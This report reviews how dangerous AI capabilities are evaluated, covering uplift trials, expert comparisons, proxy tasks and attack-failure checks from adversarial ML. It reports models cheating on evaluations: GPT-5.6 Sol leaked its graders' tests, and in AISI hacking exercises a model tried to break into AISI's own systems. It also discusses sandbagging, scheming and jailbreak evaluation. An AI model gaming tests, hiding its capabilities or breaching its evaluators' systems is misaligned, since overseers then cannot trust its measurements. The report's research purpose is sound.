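Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed developers' reports for *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* and found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't explain how often it still refused, and it published no results for the safeguarded version. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model on any data they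 liked. Meta published a single sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. In a separate hacking study, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they kept refusing requests. The review mostly covers models from 2024, and OpenAI's current framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the two results together lead to different decisions:

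| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Complies | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe to offer online, if the developer protects the weights |
| Dangerous | Complies | Not safe to release in any form yet |

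They tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Unsafe requests answered |
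|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar values in the first column, but in the second, o1's value is similar to those of the two weaker models. Someone with only one column would miss one of these differences.

The conclusions also depend on how much knowledge counts as dangerous. With a threshold of 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but with a threshold of 80%, none of the four models is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues rightly offer the figures as an illustration, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six. They are less cautious in suggesting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro may be safe even as open-weight models. Such a score is only a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights could elicit.

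One objection is that a safety case needs only one good argument, so if a model can't do anything dangerous, it doesn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers should find out whether their safeguards work before they have a model that needs them.

### People with and without the model

For misuse, the most direct comparison is between people who have the model and people who don't. In an uplift trial, researchers assign participants at random to one group or the other, so that on average the groups differ only in their access to AI. Then

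uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Much depends on what the control group may use. If its members have no internet access, the model gets credit for everything they could have found with a search engine, and the trial overstates uplift. If some of them secretly use a chatbot, the trial understates it. Suppose that a share c of the control group does this and benefits as much as the other group. Then

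measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If a fifth of the control group cheats, a true uplift of 20 points looks like 16.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology, could not rule out such cheating. The researchers thought it unlikely for most of the written tasks, because the participants were mainly staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. For the same reason, participants may have tried less hard than a real attacker would. In a virology task, the researchers gave novices the published paper that the task was based on. This probably reduced the measured uplift, since a model can help novices find the right paper.

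Participants also need to know how to use the model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts wrote better prompts, with more technical detail, and got better results when they handed whole tasks to an AI assistant. A trial with poorly trained participants can therefore understate what a practiced user would gain. But if training makes participants better at using AI than the novices in the threat model, the trial can overstate what those novices would gain.

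Some tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked on tasks that together resemble a procedure for building a virus from genetic material. The control group had the internet. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without. By a rough calculation, this result is compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would nearly double it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

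### RAND's novices and RAND's agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial on hacking that RAND, a policy research organization, ran for AISI. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with a technical background. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

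Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation, rather than help with every step.

Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards on. A version that didn't refuse might have helped more, so an uplift trial should also specify which version of the model people used.

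RAND published these results in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a re-test of the same challenges with the coding agent Claude Code. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

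The researchers operated the agent themselves instead of running a second trial, so they didn't measure how many novices could install it and get the same results. The models were also newer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using an agent instead of a chatbot. In one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

The difference is still too big to dismiss. Almost none of the trial's participants could finish the harder chains in eight hours. If just half of novices could repeat what the researchers did with Claude Code, uplift on those chains would be close to 50 percentage points.

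The most likely explanation is that people had been the bottleneck. A chatbot can explain an attack, but the user still has to carry it out and notice what went wrong. An agent does most of this itself, so the user's skill matters much less. The trial's result may have been correct for novices with chatbots, but by the time it came out, novices could use agents, which were much better.

### Skilled humans on the same task

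Developers also want to know whether a model can match experts, particularly at AI research, since a model that can do this work could speed up the development of its successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 recruited experts on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models and experts only described experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them all out, so that the test would measure skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results rather than coding. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

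Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

for the same score. If a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. But its final results, measured as improvement over a deliberately naive solution, were only 1.14 times as good as the expert's. Progress on these problems slows down over time, so a researcher can be much faster without ending up far ahead.

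The scoring rule may exaggerate differences in speed. When two runs end with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn use the lower final score and count the weaker run as having used its whole budget. If the weaker run is an expert who reached their best result after 25 hours and then got stuck, the expert counts as having needed 40. The rule is defensible because the expert couldn't do better in the time left, but it makes the ratio larger. The choice of measure matters even more for the trend. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has been doubling only about every 14.6 months.

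At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. They averaged the model's results over six runs. If three experts score 60, 80 and 100, a model that averages 90 beats the typical expert but falls short of the baseline. This comparison makes Opus 5.5's result more impressive, but it would be a bad choice for a developer who wanted to show that a model was not dangerous, because a model falls short more easily when the experts are stronger.

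Conditions were slightly unequal in other ways. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study can't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who uses AI. They also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor rejected about six of their experiment descriptions per run, usually for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time, so they probably did the experts limited harm.

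A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. For the price of the expert's run, a lab could pay for about 32 Opus 5.5 runs and keep the best, as long as someone can identify it.

That was easy on these problems because every submission got a reliable score within minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The lower figure also understates the model's ability relative to the experts, who had known how their work would be scored.

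TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and other studies suggest that this is harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 77% for the researchers' own estimated agreement. But this test treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgment would lose points where it disagreed with them.

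A model's lack of a skill is informative only if the humans it is compared with showed that skill. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for components that did not exist in the literature and found none, but the experts' submissions had none either. The problems may not have called for invention, or 40 hours may have been too short for it.

### Practice tasks and real ones

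Evaluators often can't directly test the dangerous capability they are worried about. For example, they won't let a model help build a biological weapon to see whether it can, so they use practice tasks that require similar skills.

Breaking image defenses is a rare case where the real task is harmless and a program can check the result. Carlini and colleagues used this in AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether agents can break defenses without human help. It includes 24 defenses from an online course, which had rewritten published methods to make them simple and easy to analyze. It also includes 51 implementations from real research code. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unmodified images. These were the results in 2025:

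| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.5 look almost equally capable on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses on real code.

These scores are out of date, but nobody seems to have published newer ones. Given the success of the attack-writing agents in *Claudini*, current agents would probably do much better on AutoAdvExBench, but the gap between exercises and real code could persist.

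An earlier version of the study shows where the gap came from. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the best attacker of real code at that point. It got this far with the 51 real defenses:

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Got the defense running in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtained a gradient | 22 |
| Made a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Made a full attack work | 11 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent never got the defense running. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Sonnet 3.7 broke 35% of the 31 defenses it got running, closer to its 54% on the exercises. Messy code therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. For instance, when a defense obfuscated its gradients, the agent never worked out the right fix.

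An easy proxy overstates capability because its writer has already done part of the work. The course had removed the irrelevant code and outdated libraries, leaving mostly the interesting part of the problem. Students can also assume that an exercise has a solution, but a real attacker can't, since some of the real defenses may be unbreakable. Carlini and colleagues included at least one form of adversarial training among them. The strongest known attacks on the version by Madry and colleagues still leave it with just over half of its normal accuracy, which would not count as a success.

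A badly built proxy has the opposite effect, because it adds obstacles that a real attacker wouldn't face. Meta's buffer-overflow test gave the model no debugger and no second try, and a small token budget can also be an obstacle. Scores on real tasks can be too low as well. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses in AutoAdvExBench until Carlini and colleagues built an agent that divided the work into the four stages above. A person who fixed the outdated function calls by hand might also have got much more out of the same model. The 13% and 30% scores are for agents working alone, and a skilled attacker using an agent could have done better.

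The most reassuring evidence that a model is safe is its failure on a well-built exercise that is clearly easier than the real task. Success on such an exercise doesn't show whether the model can do the real task. But this reasoning assumes that a model that does worse on the exercises will also do worse on the real task, which isn't always true. Sonnet 3.7 broke fewer of the 24 exercises than Sonnet 3.5 did (13 versus 18), but nearly twice as many real defenses.

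## Where does the comparison with broken defenses fail?

The history of image defenses suggests a simple argument for distrusting a capability test that finds nothing:

1. When designers of image defenses tried to fool their own models and failed, other researchers usually succeeded.
2. A dangerous capability evaluation that finds nothing is also a failed search with limited time, money and ideas.
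3. So a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability deserves about as much doubt as a claim that a defense is robust.

The record supports the claim about image defenses, at least for those that researchers chose to attack again. Capability testers also clearly have limited resources. But the conclusion depends on two more assumptions, either of which could be false: that dangerous capabilities are about as common in tested models as adversarial examples are in defended classifiers, and that capability testers miss them about as often as defense evaluators missed adversarial examples.

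### Base rates

Nearly every undefended image classifier has adversarial examples. Schwinn and colleagues note that white-box attacks could generally break such models completely, whatever their size. Someone who claims to have built a robust classifier is therefore claiming to have removed a flaw that almost all similar models have.

A claim that a model can't do something is often much less surprising than a claim that a defense works. No scaffold will get GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to take over a corporate network. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited from the Naptime scaffold that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much.

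Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let m be the chance that the test misses a capability the model has. If the test never reports a capability that isn't there, then

P(capable | nothing found) = p·m / ( p·m + (1 − p) )

The same formula works for a classifier that may have adversarial examples. With some invented numbers, a failed search leaves these probabilities:

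| Probability before the search | After a search that misses 30% of the time | After a search that misses 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (a classifier has adversarial examples) | 97% | 99% |
| 50% (a model has a capability) | 23% | 44% |
| 10% (a model has a capability) | 3% | 8% |

The better search barely changes the conclusion about the classifier, but it changes the estimate for the capability from unlikely to very unlikely. Search quality matters most in the middle row, where many frontier models may belong. Evaluators care most about models close to a dangerous threshold, and a capability absent from one version may appear in the next. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to solve AISI's Cooling Tower range, but a later one solved it.

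Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to tests of harmful behavior. The odds that a model is dangerous change by the factor

P(nothing found | dangerous) / P(nothing found | safe)

Suppose a tester tries 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If a dangerous model would give one on 1 in 100 prompts and an acceptable model on 1 in 200, this clean result is about 0.07 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the acceptable one, which is strong evidence of safety. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is 0.77 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks nearly worthless, but that benchmarks of any practical size can't rule out sufficiently rare failures.

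Skilled testers can do much better. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (testers who play the attacker) gets harmful results from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence in the 1-in-1,000 case. But if the team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failure would cut the odds by only a third.

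These calculations treat repeated tests as independent. Two attempts by the same team with the same scaffold would probably miss the same things, so a second failure to elicit a capability is weaker evidence of its absence than the first. A model that sandbags whenever it detects a test could hide the capability in any number of tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, or covertly working against the people overseeing them. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found that tests of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) moderately supported the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the specific behaviors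 those tests measure. They treated whether poor test results imply incapability in real use as a separate question.

Capability re-tests also have a more mixed record than attacks on image defenses. Naptime overturned Meta's results, but METR has tried Claude Code or Codex on at least five models and seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds, though its tests of Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were less thorough. METR was checking its own work and mostly changed only the scaffold, so this differs from an outside team trying to prove it wrong. Still, some capability measurements have held up when testers tried a different scaffold.

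### What counts as success

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that security problems with language models are worse than the image problems that researchers failed to solve. Carlini and Tramèr had broken many of the image defenses.

One difference is that jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. There is no natural limit on what a jailbreaker may change, because harmful text is harmful whatever the prompt was. Researchers also let attackers fine-tune language models or delete some of their weights, and the same access would make attacking an image classifier trivial. It also isn't always clear what counts as an attack, since a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.

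The search is harder too. Attackers often have to pursue a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. To test a developer's claim that a model can withstand fine-tuning, evaluators have to search through possible changes to its weights, and a model may have a thousand times as many weights as an image has values.

Evaluators then often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that gets past a defense may also cause the judge to count it as a failure. A defense could even use the same judge to block answers, which would guarantee a perfect score.

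Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues counter that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

Safeguard tests on language models deserve more doubt than the record of broken image defenses suggests, because automated attacks on these models have been unreliable. Schwinn and colleagues observed in early 2025 that such attacks usually succeeded well under 100% of the time even against undefended models, so a failed attack was weak evidence that a defense worked. Attacks have since improved, and the search attack by Nasr and colleagues nearly always worked on three of the four undefended models they tested.

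Not all capability tests have these problems. In a hacking exercise, success can be as clear as a wrong label on an image, because the agent either finds the hidden string or doesn't. Long answers about biology are harder to grade.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model also helps with the search. Unless it refuses or sandbags, a model asked to break into a server will look for a way in, notice its mistakes and try again. Testers who can fine-tune the model can also follow a gradient through its weights. These advantages should make a missed capability less likely than a missed adversarial example, at least on tasks that a program can check. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that elicitation may become easier as developers train models to act as agents, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

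### The worst case and the real attacker

A claim of white-box robustness covers every attack within the stated limits, but a capability evaluator can make a narrower claim, for example that no small criminal group could get dangerous help from a model. If a government laboratory with far more money and skill later gets such help from the model, the narrower claim may still be true.

European rules allow claims of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must match their elicitation to the abilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use. In the code's glossary, the European Commission (2025) describes elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The glossary also describes a non-state attacker as about ten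 experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of their own. This description concerns hostile operations in general, but capability testers could use a similar one to judge how hard they need to try.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. The developer has a red team stand in for the attackers. If the team is at least as good as they are, then

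what attackers can elicit ≤ what the red team elicits ≤ what the model can do

The red team's score is a lower bound on the model's capability, but also an upper bound on what weaker attackers can achieve. The upper bound can't support a claim that a defense withstands every permitted attack, because that claim also covers attackers stronger than the red team.

The bound depends on a comparison of labor and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for and has more skill. That seems reasonable, but variety matters as well as skill. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, even the best participant who attempted every scenario failed on some that other participants beat. A large and varied group of attackers could find an attack that a more skilled team missed.

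The bound also holds only if the model and its surroundings stay the same. No red team can match the entire research community, which may publish a much better scaffold next year. Redwood Research suggests forecasting such improvements or repeating the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests lets the red team use the new methods too, but it works only while the developer keeps the model on secure servers.

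Some powerful attackers may not use the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a government with its own experts might find it easier to carry out an attack directly, unless the model offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses a different worry, which is that something the model encounters in use could unlock dangerous behavior it didn't show in testing. This could happen without any human attacker, so comparing the red team with human attackers doesn't help.

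Redwood Research discusses two ways to argue that a test has ruled this out. One is to prompt a version of the model that developers trained only to be helpful. The testers have to list the ways it might underperform, such as sandbagging, remaining reluctance to cause harm, or imitating a human instead of using its full ability. They then argue that the training removed most of these and that the rest are unlikely.

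Testers can also try to counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous skill. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms during training, the training penalizes this, and the penalty removes the behavior. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training may leave the sandbagging unchanged.

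Human demonstrations can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent that learned to imitate the experts could do worse.

The comparison with image defenses is stronger for accidents and misaligned models than for misuse. Testers only have to outperform the relevant attackers to rule out misuse, but ruling out dangerous behavior by the model itself requires them to cover every situation the model might operate in. Designers of image defenses were trying to do something close to this.

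### Scores that are too high

A model can sometimes pass a capability test without the intended skill, so scores can be too high as well as too low.

The clearest example is METR (2026)'s evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

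| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In Bayesian terms, the test added little evidence, so the conclusion depended mostly on METR's prior expectations.

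AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behavior tried to cheat in some hacking exercises. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. If it had found the answer there, its score would have been wrong, but the break-in would have demonstrated another dangerous capability. Evaluators who simply discard such runs can lose useful evidence.

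Cheating can also have a tiny effect on scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of its logs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and at least 0.1% on a software benchmark. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 using answers from the internet, one case of o3 doing so, and none for nine other models.

Unrealistic help can raise scores too, for instance when a simulated network has no defenders. Scoring mistakes can raise or lower scores. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, its software initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

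False successes matter most when a capability is unlikely to begin with. Suppose that 2% of models have it, and that a test detects it 90% of the time but also gives a false alarm for 5% of models without it. The probability that a model with a positive result really has the capability is

0.02 × 0.90 / ( 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 ) ≈ 27%

Most positive results would therefore be false alarms. But overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates, because a success leaves a transcript that evaluators can read, and they can rerun the task with the loophole closed. After a failed search, they have no record of the method that would have worked.

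### Missed capabilities and false alarms

How much doubt is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous after a failed search. A precaution is worth taking when

P × cost of a missed capability > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are justified whenever P is above about 1%. The 3% in the earlier table, for an unlikely capability after a good search, would still justify them. If a miss is only ten times as bad, P has to be above about 9%, so 3% isn't enough.

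The best argument for giving misses more weight than false alarms is that the harm from a miss may be irreversible and fall mostly on people who had no say in the decision. A developer may learn about a missed capability only after someone has used it, but more testing can often expose a false alarm. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra weeks before it concluded that the model had Critical cyber capability. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks handling a dangerous model with weaker security.

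False alarms do harm that is easy to overlook. They can lead to restrictions that keep a model from people who would use it to find security flaws or develop medicines, and repeated false warnings make people less likely to believe a true one. If evaluators dismiss every negative result, developers have little reason to test carefully, since a thorough search earns no more trust than a careless one. Kaur compares this to medicine, where regulators once accepted small trials without observed side effects as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators required trials large enough to detect harm, rather than abandoning trials.

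The case for caution seems strongest when a developer wants to release a model's weights, because the developer can't undo the release if later tests find a dangerous capability. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor use, test again and withdraw access, so a missed capability may do less damage before someone notices. How burdensome the precaution is also matters, because a small chance of a missed capability can justify another week of testing without justifying a year's delay.

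## How can an evaluator tell a weak test from a weak model?

A model can stay accurate under attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak, so researchers who study image defenses have developed checks on the attack itself. Many of these checks compare two attacks, one of which should always do at least as well as the other. If that attack does worse, the test is flawed, whether or not the model is robust.

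### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can keep improving on its first step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. This happened in Xie and colleagues' tests of random resizing.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. White-box attackers can do everything that black-box attackers can, and they also have the gradient. If they do worse, the gradient is probably misleading them, as it did with thermometer encoding.
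3. Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes to thousands of pixel values rarely push the model in a useful direction, so a working gradient attack should easily beat 100,000 random tries.
5. A larger limit on changes does not raise success. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

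Apart from random search, these signs rest on one piece of logic. If set B contains every attack in set A, then

success of the best attack in B ≥ success of the best attack in A

so a worse result from B means that the attackers searched it badly. The absence of a warning sign proves much less. Xiao and colleagues looked for the second sign in k-Winners-Take-All, found nothing wrong, and still had a defense with almost no robustness. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not catch every case.

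### Debugging the attack

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues also recommends doubling the number of steps in an attack. If success rises, the attack had stopped too soon. This check is easy to confuse with the fifth sign. Success should rise with a larger limit on changes because attackers gain more power, but it should eventually level off with more steps because they are only searching the same space for longer. White-box attacks on common image datasets generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attackers have sometimes needed a million.

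Evaluators can test an attack by running it on a simplified version of the defense. For example, if the defense makes random choices, they can hold those choices constant. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Evaluators should also try any new attack on models they know to be weak, including models broken on purpose.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, a strong defense, misses some.

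Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six measurements that a program can make:

| Indicator | What the program detects | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the troublesome layer (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points or random choices |
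| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained failure | Even unlimited changes don't fool the model | Change the loss |

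Checking the indicators in order saves work. Evaluators measure the first two on a few images before the attack, since either problem would make a full run useless. They then run the attack, check the next three, make repairs and repeat. They turn to the last indicator only if the attack still fails for no apparent reason.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Fixing this and other problems lowered the measured accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still gave warnings, and these warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the defense's accuracy to almost zero.

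No indicator flagged an undefended model or a soundly evaluated, adversarially trained one. But one indicator, unconstrained failure, appeared in all six recent defenses that Pintor and colleagues tested with standard attacks, and they called those evaluations unreliable. This may be too harsh, since most of the six used forms of adversarial training, which has generally held up. An attack that sometimes gets stuck can also still give a roughly correct estimate of accuracy.

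### Planting a flaw

A more direct check is to change the model so that adversarial examples are known to exist, then see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this by replacing only the last layer of each defended network, so most of the defense stayed the same.

For each test image, they generated random changes well inside the limit and at least one right at the limit. They trained the new last layer to give the two groups different labels. If the layer separated the groups perfectly, every image in the second group was an adversarial example by construction. They then ran the original attack on the modified network. They also tried a similar number of random changes, because an attack's success is weak evidence that it works if random changes succeed just as often.

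Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks on images that each had a planted adversarial example, and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Stronger attacks broke all thirteen defenses, including two that nobody had broken before. In one case, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images because a bug was changing the model's behavior during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and ran PGD for 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found all the planted examples, and the defense's accuracy fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

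The two flawed evaluations that passed did so for different reasons. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model gave it instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal the problem because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random changes found them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier only until the attack passes.

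The test also estimates how often evaluators' search misses a flaw that exists, which they would otherwise have to guess. If an attack misses 96% of planted flaws, its failure is almost no evidence that a model is sound. By Bayes' rule, it would lower the estimated probability that the model is vulnerable from 50% to only 49%. This assumes that planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.

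### The same checks for capabilities

Most of these checks have a counterpart in capability testing. In the table, "yes" means that researchers have made the comparison on language models, though often for another purpose:

| Problem with an attack | Warning sign in a capability test | Tried on language models? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack beats iterative attack | A plain agent beats an elaborate one | Yes, in comparisons of scaffolds |
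| Black-box attack beats white-box attack | A simple prompt beats a tuned prompt or fine-tuning | Yes, for fine-tuning, by Che and colleagues |
| Unlimited changes don't always work | The agent fails even with a full walkthrough | Partly; O'Brien and colleagues supplied passages containing the answers |
| Random search finds what gradients miss | Many fresh attempts beat one long run with the same total budget | Yes, in *When Agents Slow Down* |
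| Larger limit doesn't raise success | Hints don't raise the score | Partly; Glazunov and Brand added a one-sentence hint |
| Doubling the steps raises success | The score is still rising when the budget ends | Yes, by McFadyen and colleagues |
| Silent success | The agent finds the answer, but the score records a failure | Yes, in METR's comparison of scaffolds |
| Attack fails on a model known to be weak | The method can't reproduce an older model's best known score | Only proposed |
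| Attack misses planted examples | Testers can't recover a planted skill | Yes, in research; only proposed as a routine check before release |

These checks are less conclusive for capability tests than for robustness defenses. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient, but an elaborate agent can't always behave like a plain one. It may spend so many tokens on planning that it runs out before it finishes. If a plain agent scores higher, evaluators should report that score, but they can't conclude that the elaborate agent has a bug. The difference may also be noise, since most capability tests have far fewer tasks than an image test has images.

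Time limits can cause the same confusion. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with the scaffold Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. Most of the gap between scaffolds disappeared when runs were given up to 32 times as long.

The planted-skill check uses password-locked models, or others with a skill that researchers have hidden. Testers who don't know how to unlock the skill apply their usual elicitation methods, and the evaluator calculates

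share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Whether a test recovers a deliberately hidden skill depends on how the researchers hid it. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered abilities on multiple-choice questions, whether the researchers had hidden them with a password alone or with a password and circuit breaking. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by circuit breaking. A team that relied on prompts could recover an easy planted skill and still miss one that is harder to reach.

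### How AISI structures elicitation

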